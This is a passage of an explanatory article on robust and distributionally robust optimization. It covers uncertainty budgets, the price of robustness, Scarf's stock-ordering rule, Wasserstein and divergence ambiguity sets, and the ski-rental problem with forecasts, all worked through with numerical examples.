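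With five uncertain coefficients, the budget has to cover all five. If each error is equally likely to be good or bad, all five will be bad about 3% of the time (1 in 32), so a plan that can't withstand five bad errors may fail more often than the 1% allowed. Budgets help a lot when many small errors can offset one another, but not at all when a plan depends on a few large ones.

These probabilities apply to one constraint at a time. If a plan has 50 constraints, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%. Some constraints also shouldn't be allowed to fail. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) recommends using sets that cover every possible outcome for hard constraints, such as the rule that a flow cannot be negative. It reserves budgeted or ellipsoidal sets for softer constraints, such as a renewable power target that the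 grid can help meet.

### The price in three tests

Bertsimas and Sim called what a plan gives up for protection the *price of robustness*. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines it as the performance a robust plan loses in the nominal scenario, where every estimate turns out right. In the wall example, the price is 7 of 200 sections (3.5%) for a 1% chance of failure and 34 sections (17%) for full protection.

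The first of the three tests in *The Price of Robustness* was a knapsack problem, in which the planner picks the most valuable set of items that a container can carry. There were 200 items, and each weight could be off by 10% either way. The unprotected plan was worth 5,592. Full protection reduced this by 5.5%, to 5,283. An uncertainty budget of 36.8 reduced it by only 1.54%, to 5,506, with at most a 0.57% chance of overloading the container.

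Going from the budgeted plan to the fully protected one reduces value by another 223 and removes a failure chance of at most 0.57%. For a planner who minimises expected loss, that is worthwhile only if the loss from an overload exceeds about 39,000, roughly seven times the value of everything in the container. The budgeted plan is much easier to justify because it reduces value by 86 and removes a failure chance of nearly 50%, which is worthwhile if the loss from an overload exceeds about 175.

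In the portfolio test, more protection made the plan worse on almost every measure. An investor divided money among 150 stocks, whose expected returns ranged from 1.150 per dollar for the safest to 1.200 for the riskiest. Raising Γ from 40 to 45 cut the portfolio's expected return from 1.168 to 1.150. The lowest return in the simulations rose only from 1.125 to 1.127, while the standard deviation rose from 0.013 to 0.024.

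This happened because the robust calculation measures safety by the worst case. At a budget of 40, the investor holds all 150 stocks, with less money in the riskier ones. At 45, so many holdings fail together in the worst case that spreading the money no longer helps, and the investor puts everything into the single safest stock. This slightly improves the worst case but leaves no other holdings to offset that stock's ups and downs. If returns vary only by ordinary chance, the investor has given up 1.8 cents of expected return per dollar and holds a more volatile portfolio.

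Budgets helped less in the third test, PILOT4, a problem from a public library of linear programs that researchers use to test algorithms. Full protection worsened the objective value by 7.11%. Accepting a 15.9% chance of failure in each constraint reduced that loss only to 6.51%, so a large increase in risk recovered less than a tenth of it. This is probably because some of the constraints contain only one uncertain coefficient, or very few, which leaves a budget little or nothing to average over.

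*Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, reaches the same view from road networks. The price of robustness is low when a planner can avoid a bottleneck by a route that is nearly as good, and high when the only alternative is a long detour. The tutorial recommends calculating the price in each case before dismissing robust methods as too conservative. That seems right, because the price in the three tests above ranged from almost nothing to nearly that of full worst-case planning.

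### What the price leaves out

The price of robustness compares a robust plan with a nominal plan when all the estimates are correct. This favors the nominal plan, which can violate its constraints when the estimates are wrong. The knapsack worth 5,592 is overweight about half the time, and the town's order for 200 sections goes over budget about as often. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed in 2000, as Goerigk and Khosravi recall, that even slight changes in the data of linear programs can push an optimal plan so far outside its constraints that it becomes practically useless.

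A fairer comparison includes the cost of repairing each plan when it turns out to be infeasible. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) does this for a problem of storing and buying electric power. The modellers first scaled back each plan's charging and discharging until it met the actual limits, then bought power to fill the gap. After these repairs, a small amount of protection made the robust plans over 1.1% cheaper than the nominal one, even though their worst violations still averaged about 40%, compared with 42.3% for the nominal plan.

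The measure can also overstate the cost of protection. Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2019), in *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization*, study a power grid that pays a penalty for wind energy it cannot use. The worst case for this grid is a very windy day. Once the wind exceeds what the grid can absorb, a larger budget adds penalties to the calculated cost but doesn't change the plan, because the operator can do nothing more. They propose finding the range of wind that could still affect the decision and protecting only against that range.

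A more serious problem is that the failure bound assumes independent errors. Suppose the price of steel moves the cost of all 200 wall sections together. If this shared error is equally likely to be anywhere between its lowest and highest values, a reserve sized for 33.9 bad prices runs out whenever steel rises by more than 17% of its maximum increase, which happens about 41% of the time instead of 1%. *Robust Optimization for Green Ammonia Production* assumes that errors are independent across hours and power sources, which is implausible for weather because one calm hour tends to follow another.

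These probabilities also assume that errors average zero, which is often untrue of builders' estimates. If sections overrun by an average of a quarter of the maximum error, the expected total overrun on 200 sections is equivalent to 50 sections at their maximum error, and a reserve for 33.9 will usually be too small. The planner can correct a known bias by changing the estimates, but raising Γ is a clumsy way to deal with an unknown one. None of these probabilities hold if an opponent chooses which coefficients are wrong.

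### Bad days aimed at the chosen plan

A budget weakens the imagined opponent, but that opponent can still see the plan. *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) shows how this can affect a robust plan when the real environment does not respond to it.

Suppose an ambulance dispatcher in the harbour town must choose between two routes during a flash flood. Route A takes 10 minutes on a dry day and has three stretches of road, each of which could add 10 minutes. Route B takes 14 minutes and has three other stretches, each of which could add 4. With Γ = 2, at most two stretches on a route are delayed, so route A could take up to 30 minutes and route B up to 22, and the robust choice is B.

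The 22-minute figure comes from a scenario in which two stretches of route B flood and none of route A does, so route A would take 10 minutes. The dispatcher has chosen the slower road to protect against a flood that leaves the faster one dry. Sturt proves that this happens whenever the robust choice has at least Γ uncertain parts and there is a best unprotected choice that shares none of them.

Local knowledge can rule out such scenarios. An experienced dispatcher may not know which roads will flood but may be confident that no route will take less than 15 minutes in a storm like this. Route A must then use at least half a unit of the budget, which leaves at most 1.5 units for route B and cuts its worst time to 14 + 1.5 × 4 = 20 minutes. Under the conditions above, any such belief improves the guarantee, as long as it puts the fastest possible trip above its dry-day time and is consistent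 with some scenario in the set.

Such beliefs can improve the guarantee by at most the gap between two worst cases, one where the dispatcher chooses before seeing the flood and one where the dispatcher chooses after. The best guarantee is 22 minutes in the first case and about 18.6 minutes in the second. Sturt shows that this gap, here 3.4 minutes, is exactly the largest possible improvement when finding a plan's worst case is a convex problem (roughly, one where any mixture of two permitted scenarios is also permitted and the objective has a suitable shape). The dispatcher must still choose before seeing the flood, so the gain comes from excluding floods that are bad only because they happen to hit the chosen route.

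The belief could be wrong, so Sturt proposes showing planners how a plan's guarantee changes with the strength of the belief, and what the guarantee is if the belief is false. For route B, that second guarantee is still 22 minutes.

### Fixed plans against plans that can adapt

Many plans can leave some decisions until after the uncertainty resolves. A town can stock some sandbags before the storm season and buy more when it sees the forecast. A *static* robust plan fixes everything in advance, so it can be much more expensive than a plan that adapts.

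Bertsimas and Goyal (2010), in *On the Power of Robust Solutions in Two-Stage Stochastic and Adaptive Optimization Problems*, found a limit on this loss. The planner chooses x now and y(b) after learning the needs b, so that

Ax + By(b) ≥ b,

and wants the lowest expected total cost. The static plan uses one fixed y that works for every b in the uncertainty set. Its cost is at most twice the expected cost of the best adaptive plan, provided that:

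- only the needs b are uncertain, and the costs are known;
- the costs, decisions and needs are never negative;
- the uncertainty set and the probability distribution are both symmetric around the same centre b₀;
- the later decisions can take fractional values.

The proof starts with the best adaptive plan and replaces its later decisions with their average, ȳ. Averaging the constraint over all outcomes gives Ax + Bȳ ≥ b₀, so doubling the plan covers 2b₀. Because the set is symmetric about b₀, it contains 2b₀ − b whenever it contains b. The set contains no negative needs, so 2b₀ − b is never negative and every b is at most 2b₀. The doubled plan therefore covers every b. It costs twice as much as the adaptive plan, and the best static plan can't cost more than that.

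The factor of two can occur. If a town will need anywhere from 0 to 100 loads of sand, with all amounts equally likely, waiting means buying 50 loads on average, while a static plan must buy 100. Symmetry keeps the loss this low. Suppose the town needs 100 loads with a probability of 1% and none otherwise. Waiting then means buying one load on average, while the static plan must still buy 100. Bertsimas and Goyal also showed that the loss has no upper limit when both costs and needs are uncertain, even if everything is symmetric.

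Severe storms look much more like the 1% case than the symmetric one. The bound is therefore reassuring for ordinary fluctuations in demand, but not for rare disasters. It also assumes that the town can still buy sand after a bad forecast, at a price it knew beforehand.

Data can reduce the performance lost to caution in these two-stage problems. One method draws a small uncertainty set around each past observation and shrinks the sets as observations accumulate, so the plan approaches the best one for the true distribution. Dai and Ho (2026), in *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?*, found that a technical condition behind this result can fail when the possible outcomes form a budgeted set. If the uncertain numbers can deviate in only one direction, setting the budget slightly off a whole number, such as 10.01 instead of 10, restores the condition.

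### Setting the budget from records

The formulas so far take the ranges and the budget as given. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, point out that researchers have studied budgeted sets for over twenty years without a principled way of constructing them from observed data. They propose one for cost records. It compares the budgeted set with the list of recorded outcomes in both directions:

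- α is the smallest factor by which the planner must scale up the records so that, for every outcome in the budgeted set, some mixture of records is at least as costly in every coefficient.
- β is the smallest factor by which the planner must scale up the budgeted set so that, for every record, some outcome in the set is at least as costly in every coefficient.

A plan that is optimal for the budgeted set then has a worst recorded cost at most αβ times the lowest that any plan can achieve. In one illustration, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the multiple is at most 1.56. The guarantee holds for any problem with non-negative costs and decisions, so a town could prepare one set from its traffic records and use it for both ambulances and snow ploughs.

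Their simplest construction, the "outer heuristic", takes the lowest recorded value of each cost as its base and the distance to the highest as its deviation. For each record, it then adds up the fractions of these deviations that occurred, and it sets Γ to the largest total. The resulting set contains every record, so β is at most 1.

The set can also contain many outcomes that are not in the records. A small example in the paper has three costs and two records, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These could represent damage to three streets in two storms, one from the south and one from the north. The outer heuristic gives each street a base of 0, a deviation of 1 and a shared budget of 2. The resulting set includes (1, 0, 1), in which a southern street and the northern street flood together, although neither storm flooded both. The guarantee is a factor of 2. A set with bases of (½, ½, 0), deviations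 of 1 and a budget of 1 fits the pattern better and has a guarantee of 1.5.

Finding the best set is hard. Fairbrother and colleagues prove that even calculating α is NP-hard in general, and they tested their exact method only on records with three costs. The outer heuristic takes seconds. On synthetic data, its plans were close to the true robust optimum, usually much closer than guaranteed. On travel times for 1,318 road segments in Chicago, with between 50 and 1,000 recorded scenarios, it again gave the best guarantees of the fast methods.

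These results show that a budgeted set can replace a long list of scenarios with little loss. But the benchmark is itself a worst-case plan, the one with the lowest cost on its worst recorded day, so the results don't establish that the budgeted plan is cheap on an ordinary day. If the benchmark is over-conservative, a plan that closely approximates it will be too.

When records are good enough to estimate each coefficient's average and standard deviation, the planner can aim at a chosen failure rate directly. An older approach uses the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent errors approach a normal distribution, to set a limit on the unweighted sum of all the coefficients' errors. The plan must then withstand the full set of error combinations whose sum is within that limit. Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Weighted Limit Theorems*, show why this protects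 too much. Suppose three errors each lie between −1 and 1, and their sum can be at most √3 (about 1.73) in either direction. A plan that uses only the first two coefficients shouldn't have to guard against a joint error of 2, which exceeds the limit. But the set includes the errors (1, 1, −1), because the third error, which has no effect on this plan, brings the sum down to 1.

Their solution is to apply the theorem to the sum that the plan actually uses. With average μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ for each coefficient, the constraint becomes

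Σ μⱼxⱼ + z √(Σ σⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b,

where z is 1.645 for a 5% failure chance. This has the same form as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoidal margin, which would need Ω = 2.45 for the same 5%. The smaller multiplier comes from trusting the normal approximation instead of guarding against every distribution with the same range.

Bertsimas and colleagues compared the two approaches on 16,000 knapsack problems with a permitted failure rate of 5%. The plans based on the plain sum had average failure rates of at most 0.1%. In every problem where the container could hold up to 60% of the items, the limit on the sum did not change the best plan, which effectively protected each chosen item at its worst, as Soyster's method does. The new constraint raised the value of the contents by 20.9% on average, with average failure rates between 3.45% and 4.95%. The researchers did not compare it with Bertsimas and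 Sim's budget, which would have been a stronger baseline.

The gain was larger in problems with more items, for the same reason that the wall's reserve shrinks as a share of its cost. The approximation is least reliable when a few items dominate the total or when errors are strongly skewed to one side. With such skewed errors, the average failure rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 settings and reached 6% in one. The planner can correct this small excess with a slightly larger multiplier. The method still needs independent errors, as well as reliable averages and standard deviations, which a town with a short record may not have.

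## Planning against a set of possible probability distributions

A town with a short record may know roughly how much sand it uses in an average winter, and how much this varies, without knowing the odds of any particular amount. Distributionally robust optimization is a method of planning with this kind of partial knowledge. Nature draws the outcome at random, but the planner doesn't know from which distribution. The planner therefore specifies an *ambiguity set* 𝒫, which contains every distribution that could be the true one, and chooses the plan x that solves

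min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)].

Here Z is the uncertain quantity, ℓ is the loss, and E_P is again the average under P. This is maxmin expected utility expressed as a computation.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes the method as combining the probabilities of ordinary planning under risk with the worst-case focus of robust optimization. The method reduces to minimising expected loss if the set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, contains only one, and to ordinary minimax if it contains all of them. The imagined opponent still moves after seeing the plan, but it can choose only a distribution from the set, whereas under the budget Γ it chooses a limited number of values to make worse.

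### Scarf's stock-ordering rule

Kuhn and colleagues credit the economist Herbert Scarf with pioneering the approach in 1958. In his problem, a shop orders x units of a product at a cost of c each and sells them at a price of p for as long as there are buyers. Unsold units are worthless. The shop knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand, and that demand can't be negative, but nothing else about the distribution. With a = c/p, the order that makes the lowest possible expected profit as high as possible is

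x = μ + (σ/2)(1 − 2a)/√(a(1 − a)),

or nothing if a(1 + σ²/μ²) ≥ 1.

The formula comes from bounding expected unmet demand, which equals (E|D − x| + μ − x)/2, where D is demand. The average size of a deviation is at most the square root of the average squared deviation, so E|D − x| is at most √(σ² + (x − μ)²). Putting this bound into the expected profit and setting the derivative to zero gives the order above. The bound is exact only when demand is always the same distance from x, so the worst demand takes two values, one on each side of the order. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, point out that these values change with the order, which is what makes the imagined adversary powerful. If the lower value would be negative, the worst case sets it to zero instead, which leads to the second part of the rule.

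Suppose demand has a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and each unit sells for 10 and costs 4. Under Scarf's rule, a shop orders about 104 units. A shop that knew demand was normally distributed would order about 105, the point at which the chance of selling one more unit falls to 40%. If demand really is normal, the average profit is 522.6 with Scarf's order and 522.7 with the other. Scarf's order also guarantees an average profit of at least 502.0 for any demand distribution with this mean and standard deviation. In the worst such distribution, demand is 84 units with a probability of 60% and 124 with a probability of 40%.

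Robustness sacrifices almost nothing here, but it also adds almost no protection, because the order based on normal demand already guarantees 501.9. Das and colleagues recount that Scarf found similarly close results in his own example for profit margins between 5% and 95% of the price. Demand in that example had a mean of 50 and a variance of 50, so its standard deviation was only 14% of its mean.

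### Where the rule becomes expensive

If the standard deviation is instead 40 and the cost is 9, then a(1 + σ²/μ²) is 0.9 × 1.16 = 1.044, and Scarf's rule is to order nothing. A shop that knew demand was normally distributed would order about 49 units and earn about 30 on average.

For an order of 49 units, the worst-case demand is zero with a probability of 14% and 116 units otherwise, and the shop would lose about 18 on average. Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025) explain the loss in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*. A unit that costs 90% of its price has to sell at least 90% of the time to break even, but in the worst case there is only an 86% chance of any demand at all. If the shop were choosing between these two descriptions of demand, ordering nothing would be better only if it thought the two-valued one at least 62% likely, which few shopkeepers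 would. Das and colleagues quote Wang, Glynn and Ye's criticism that plans of this kind guard against unrealistic demand "while performing poorly in more likely scenarios".

The cost of caution also rises abruptly. At a cost of 9, the rule orders about 56 units when the standard deviation is just under a third of the mean, and none when it is just over. The guaranteed profit falls smoothly to zero at that point, but a shop with normally distributed demand suddenly gives up about 41 in expected profit. Whether the rule orders nothing depends on the profit margin as well as the spread of demand. *The distribution-free newsboy problem with resalable returns* found that a similar rule, for goods that customers can send back, performs well when the standard deviation is at most half the mean. The shop that ordered nothing was within that limit, at 40%, but its margin was thin.

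When stock is cheap, the rule orders too much rather than too little, and the error costs much less. At a cost of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 20, it orders about 198 units, while the best order for normal demand is 147. If demand is normal, the extra stock reduces expected profit by less than 0.5%, from 984.7 to 980.1, but it raises the guaranteed profit from 965 to 970. Das and colleagues showed that Scarf's order is optimal for a particular heavy-tailed demand distribution, in which very large values are common enough to make the variance infinite. In their simulations with high profit margins, mixing even a little heavy-tailed demand into an ordinary distribution made Scarf's order the better one. The extra stock is therefore reasonable insurance if demand occasionally surges far beyond its usual range.

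Aversion to risk can add to the effect of aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the shop with a cost of 4 and a standard deviation of 20 judges an order by the average of its worst 5% of results. If it knew that demand was normal, it would order about 62 units. If it knew only the mean and standard deviation, it would order nothing, according to a formula that Li and colleagues discuss. With the same limited knowledge but no aversion to risk, it would still order some units.

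### Sets built around the data

Scarf's ambiguity set doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. Very different distributions can share a mean and a standard deviation, so the set always includes implausible ones, as Kuhn and colleagues note, even when there are enough records to rule them out. Researchers have since built sets, called *balls*, that contain every distribution within a chosen distance, the *radius*, of the recorded distribution. If the recorded distribution approaches the true one and the planner shrinks the radius towards zero, the problem eventually becomes ordinary planning with known odds.

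A *divergence ball* measures distance by how much the probabilities of the outcomes change. If outcome i has recorded probability pᵢ and alternative probability qᵢ, the divergence is

D(q, p) = Σ pᵢ φ(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) uses a standard statistical result to set the radius at

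r = φ″(1)χ²/(2n),

where n is the number of observations and χ² is a cutoff from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are outcomes. With a 95% cutoff, the ball contains the true distribution about 95% of the time in large samples.

If the harbour town has had five severe years in a hundred, the 95% radius for the chi-squared divergence is 3.84/100. The ball contains every probability of a severe year between about 0.7% and 9.3%. That range is below 1/7, so the robust plan is to do nothing. With the same frequency over a thousand years, the top of the range would fall to about 6.4%. With n years of data, the width of the range shrinks like 1/√n, even though the radius shrinks like 1/n.

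For a small enough chi-squared ball of radius r, the worst expected loss equals the recorded average loss plus √r times the recorded standard deviation. Planning against the ball therefore adds a penalty for variability. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) describes this penalty as a correction for the optimism of planners who choose whatever did best in the record.

Both of these divergences become infinite if the alternative gives any probability to an outcome that is missing from the record. If a century passes without a severe year, the town's ball contains only the distribution in which severe years never happen, however large the radius. The robust plan is then to build nothing, although the record is compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 3%. These balls can account for rare disasters only if the planner first adds the disasters to the list of outcomes and gives them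 some probability.

A *Wasserstein ball* doesn't have this gap. The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest form, is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the town records flood heights, a ball of radius 10 centimetres around the recorded distribution includes cases where every flood is 10 centimetres higher than recorded, or where one flood in a hundred is 10 metres higher. If damage rises by at most L for each metre of water, the worst expected damage exceeds the recorded average by at most L times the radius. Planning against such a set can still be over-cautious because it allows for floods 10 metres higher than recorded, unless the town can put a ceiling on possible heights.

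As the Wasserstein radius grows, a plan can stay the same and then change abruptly, instead of becoming gradually more cautious. Suppose Scarf's shop uses a ball centred on normal demand. The worst case shifts demand downwards, and each unit of lost demand costs the shop 10 in sales. This reduces the guaranteed profit equally for all orders near the best one, so the best order stays the same until the radius reaches the expected profit divided by the price. Beyond that, the shop orders nothing. With a cost of 4 and a standard deviation of 20, the switch comes at a radius of about 52 units. With a cost of 9 and a standard deviation of 40, it comes at only 3 units, a small error in an estimate of 100.

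### What a little robustness costs

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, studied what happens when a planner adds only a small amount of robustness. They replace the fixed radius with a penalty. The planner chooses x to maximise

min over Q of { E_Q[f(x, Y)] + (1/δ) D(Q, Pₙ) },

where f is the reward, Y is the uncertain outcome and Pₙ is the recorded distribution of n observations. The imagined opponent can choose any alternative Q, but the second term makes distant ones less damaging. A higher δ means more robustness, and δ = 0 gives the plan that is best for the record.

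Their main theorem concerns the reward on new data. Compared with the plan for δ = 0, and leaving out smaller terms,

change in expected reward ≈ −Aδ² + Bδ/n,

change in variance ≈ −Cδ.

A and C are positive except in special cases, and B can have either sign. With plenty of data, halving δ halves the reduction in variance but cuts the loss in expected reward to a quarter. This is because the plan for δ = 0 is near the maximum of expected reward, where the curve is flat, so a small change in the plan lowers expected reward in proportion to the square of the change. The variance is usually not at its minimum there, so it falls in proportion to the change itself.

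The same pattern holds for the shop with a cost of 4 and normal demand. Reducing the order from 105 to 100 lowers expected profit by 2.5, or about 0.5%, and the variance of profit by 24%. Reducing it to 95 instead nearly doubles the fall in variance, to 45%, but quadruples the loss of expected profit, to 10.

Gotoh and colleagues found similar trade-offs in real data. They built portfolios of ten industry groups from 50 months of returns and estimated performance by resampling. Setting δ to 3 reduced the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and expected utility by 0.07%. In a model for diagnosing breast cancer, δ = 0.2 reduced variance by about 33% and even improved the average fit by 1.1%.

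The theorem has several conditions:

- The observations are independent and come from the same distribution as the future outcomes.
- The reward is smooth and strictly concave in the plan, so each further step in one direction helps less or hurts more.
- The divergence is smooth near the recorded distribution.
- δ is small and the number of observations is large.

The harbour town fails the second condition because it has only three plans to choose from, so it can't move gradually from no protection to modest protection. As the town enlarges its ambiguity set, it keeps the same plan until the set includes a probability of 1/7, then switches. If the true probability is 5%, the switch raises its expected loss by 6.5 a year in a single jump. Scarf's shop is in a similar position when its order drops from 56 to nothing.

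The theorem also does not determine how much the planner should value lower variance. For a large insurer, good and bad years may largely cancel out. Gotoh and colleagues value lower variance mainly because the expected reward is more sensitive to model errors when outcomes are widely spread.

A robust plan sometimes also has the higher average reward, as in the cancer example, where small samples make the ordinary plan erratic. In the portfolio test, however, every positive δ lowered the average. A follow-up paper, *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021), shows that with a moderate amount of data, a small step toward either pessimism or optimism can generally beat the ordinary plan. The better step may be toward optimism, which means planning as if nature will help, but this makes the plan more sensitive to errors. *On the Impossibility of Statistically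 Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that in large samples, under smoothness conditions, no method based on the data improves on the ordinary plan, which optimises for the record. In a stable, benign environment with a long record, the reason to use an ambiguity set is therefore to get steadier results, since the planner can't expect a higher average reward.

### Choosing the radius

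Many researchers recommend making the set large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. Gotoh and colleagues tested this on their portfolios and found that these levels corresponded to δ values of 55, 58 and 63. They judged values between 2 and 5 reasonable, because above that range the variance fell more slowly and the loss in expected utility grew. On later returns, the high-confidence portfolios had low variance but much lower expected utility, so even 90% confidence was far too cautious for this problem.

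The confidence level covers the whole distribution, but the planner needs only the features that affect the decision. This difference grows with the number of uncertain quantities. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), halving a Wasserstein radius chosen to cover the true distribution of ten quantities takes 1,024 times as much data with the simplest version of the distance. The same tutorial notes that guarantees about the plan's own performance can hold with a much smaller radius. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) describes large-sample results by Blanchet and others in which the radius shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it.

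Researchers are still working on this problem. According to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), radii from general probability bounds may depend on unknown constants and can be overly conservative in finite samples. The paper suggests starting from conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from the ranked errors of past forecasts. The resulting radius is a rough guide to scale, but it doesn't guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) instead uses a method that learns the radius from data and adds a safety margin to correct for learning errors.

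A planner can also test different amounts of robustness directly. Gotoh and colleagues use the bootstrap, which creates imitation data sets by drawing repeatedly from the record:

1. Draw n observations from the record, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the robust plan for each candidate δ from these observations.
3. Measure the mean and variance of each plan's reward on the original record.
4. Repeat many times, combine the results, and choose a δ beyond which further reductions in variance become expensive.

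Recent investment experiments support choosing a moderate radius when average performance is the goal. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) ran 500 simulations with samples of 10, 100 and 500 observations. As the radius grew, average performance on new data rose to a peak and then declined, while the results became more reliable. In *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025), one of the two robust strategies did worse with every increase in the radius.

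The advice changes when the planner mainly wants to avoid failure. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) tested plans meant to satisfy a constraint at least 90% of the time, using only 20 observations of a problem with ten variables. A radius of 0.3 or more met that target on average, and the paper recommends making the radius as large as possible to improve performance on new data. But the optimal cost rose drastically with the radius, so the recommendation suits only a planner who would accept almost any increase in cost for reliability.

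All these ways of setting the radius from a record assume that the future will resemble it. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) tested flight schedules when airspace capacity fell below the forecast. The best radius was larger for more severe reductions, and delay costs tended to rise again beyond it. Finding the best radius required comparing the costs under each reduction. An air traffic manager has to set the radius beforehand, and a long record of ordinary days is little help in predicting how large the next reduction will be.

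## Plans that hedge between a benign and a hostile environment

A planner who decides only once must choose how cautious to be in advance, but one who decides day by day can start with a plan that assumes ordinary chance and still limit the loss if that assumption is wrong. Computer scientists have worked out how much performance this hedging loses in a few simple problems, the best known of which is ski rental.

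### Renting or buying for a season of unknown length

In the ski-rental problem, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how many days the season will last. The harbour town faces the same choice if it needs emergency pumps for a wet season and can rent them for 1 a day or buy them for 100. If it knew how long the season would last, it would rent if the season was shorter than 100 days and buy at the start if it was longer, so it would never pay more than 100.

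Without that knowledge, the town can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. A season shorter than 100 days costs as little as possible, and a season of 100 days or more costs 99 + 100 = 199, just under twice the minimum. No other fixed buying day guarantees a lower ratio to the minimum, because the season might end on the day the town buys. Buying on day 50 could mean paying 149 when renting throughout would have cost 50, and buying on day 150 could mean paying 249 when buying at the start would have cost 100.

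This guarantee is expensive when the weather is predictable. If nearly every wet season lasts 200 days, the town pays 199 instead of 100 almost every year to protect itself against a rare short season.

A forecast could help, but following it blindly is risky. Suppose the town buys at once if the forecast is for 100 days or more, and otherwise rents to the end. If the forecast is 90 days and the rain lasts 1,000, the town pays 1,000 instead of 100, and a longer season would cost even more. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, limit this loss with a parameter λ between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning more trust in the forecast. The planner buys on day λb if the forecast is at least b days and on day b/λ if it is shorter, rounding both up. The cost is then at most 1 + λ times the best possible if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ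 times if it is wrong.

With b = 100 and λ = 0.25, the town buys on day 25 or day 400, and the guarantees are 1.25 and 5:

| Forecast | Buying day | Actual season | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 25 | 200 days | 124 | 100 | 1.24 |
| Long | 25 | 25 days | 124 | 25 | 4.96 |
| Short | 400 | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Short | 400 | 400 days or more | 499 | 100 | 4.99 |

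The forecast only has to predict correctly whether the season will last more or less than 100 days. A forecast of 110 days for a season of 1,000 still leads to a cost of 124.

The two wrong forecasts have nearly the same ratio, but the first wastes 99 and the second wastes 399. The cautious rule of buying on day 100 also wastes 99 in every long season. After a long forecast, buying on day 25 therefore has a lower expected cost than the cautious rule if the season turns out long more than about 57% of the time, even if every other season ends on day 25. A planner who looked only at the ratio of 5 would probably demand a much more accurate forecast.

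### Why the hedge cannot be free

Wei and Zhang (2020) show in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no choice of buying day avoids this trade-off. Suppose the forecast is for a very long season and the town wants to pay at most 1.25 times the minimum if the forecast is right. Buying on day t costs t − 1 + 100, which must be at most 125, so the town must buy by day 26. If it buys on day 26 and the season ends that day, it has paid 125 when renting would have cost 26, a ratio of about 4.8. If it buys earlier and the season ends on the day it buys, the ratio is higher. For large b, the same argument shows that any fixed rule that guarantees a ratio of 1 + λ when the forecast is right cannot guarantee a ratio below 1 + 1/λ when it is wrong.

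Choosing the buying day at random improves both guarantees. For large b and λ = 0.25, Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule has an expected cost of at most 1.13 times the minimum if the forecast is right and about 4.5 times if it is wrong. Wei and Zhang proved that this trade-off, too, is the best possible. The guarantees hold only if whatever determines the length of the season cannot respond to the day drawn.

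The trade-off also applies beyond the ski problem. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) proves the same limit for fixed rules in a more general problem, where a planner must choose points in a growing network so that at least one end of every link is chosen. The advice there is a recommended choice rather than a predicted number.

The remaining question is how much to trust the forecast. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) sets the buying day from a calibrated probability of a long season, which means that among seasons given a 90% chance of being long, about 90% are. If that probability is v, the planner buys on day b when v is at most ½, and otherwise on day

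b√((1 − v)/v).

At v = 80% the town buys on day 50, and at 90% it buys on day 33. With the 90% forecast, the average ratio is at most 1.6, compared with 2 for the cautious rule. But as v approaches 100%, the buying day approaches the start of the season, and the worst-case ratio grows without limit. The town can use the forecast instead of guessing λ only while the forecast stays calibrated.

A single number can also be a poor summary of a forecast. Suppose half of all wet seasons last 30 days and half last 200. The best plan is to rent for 30 days and buy on day 31 if it is still raining, for an average cost of 80. If the short seasons actually last 31 days, the town buys pumps on the last day of each one, and the average cost rises to 130, although the forecast was wrong by only a day. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) recommends waiting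 an extra √b days before buying, which is 10 here. This raises the average cost by 5 if the forecast is exact, but lowers it from 130 to 85.5 if the short seasons last 31 days.

Their full method also buys earlier when a season that long is unlikely under the forecast. Its extra cost over the best plan is of order √b if the forecast is right and b log b if it is badly wrong. Cui and Dinitz prove that no method with the first guarantee can improve on the second.

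### Learning without knowing the environment

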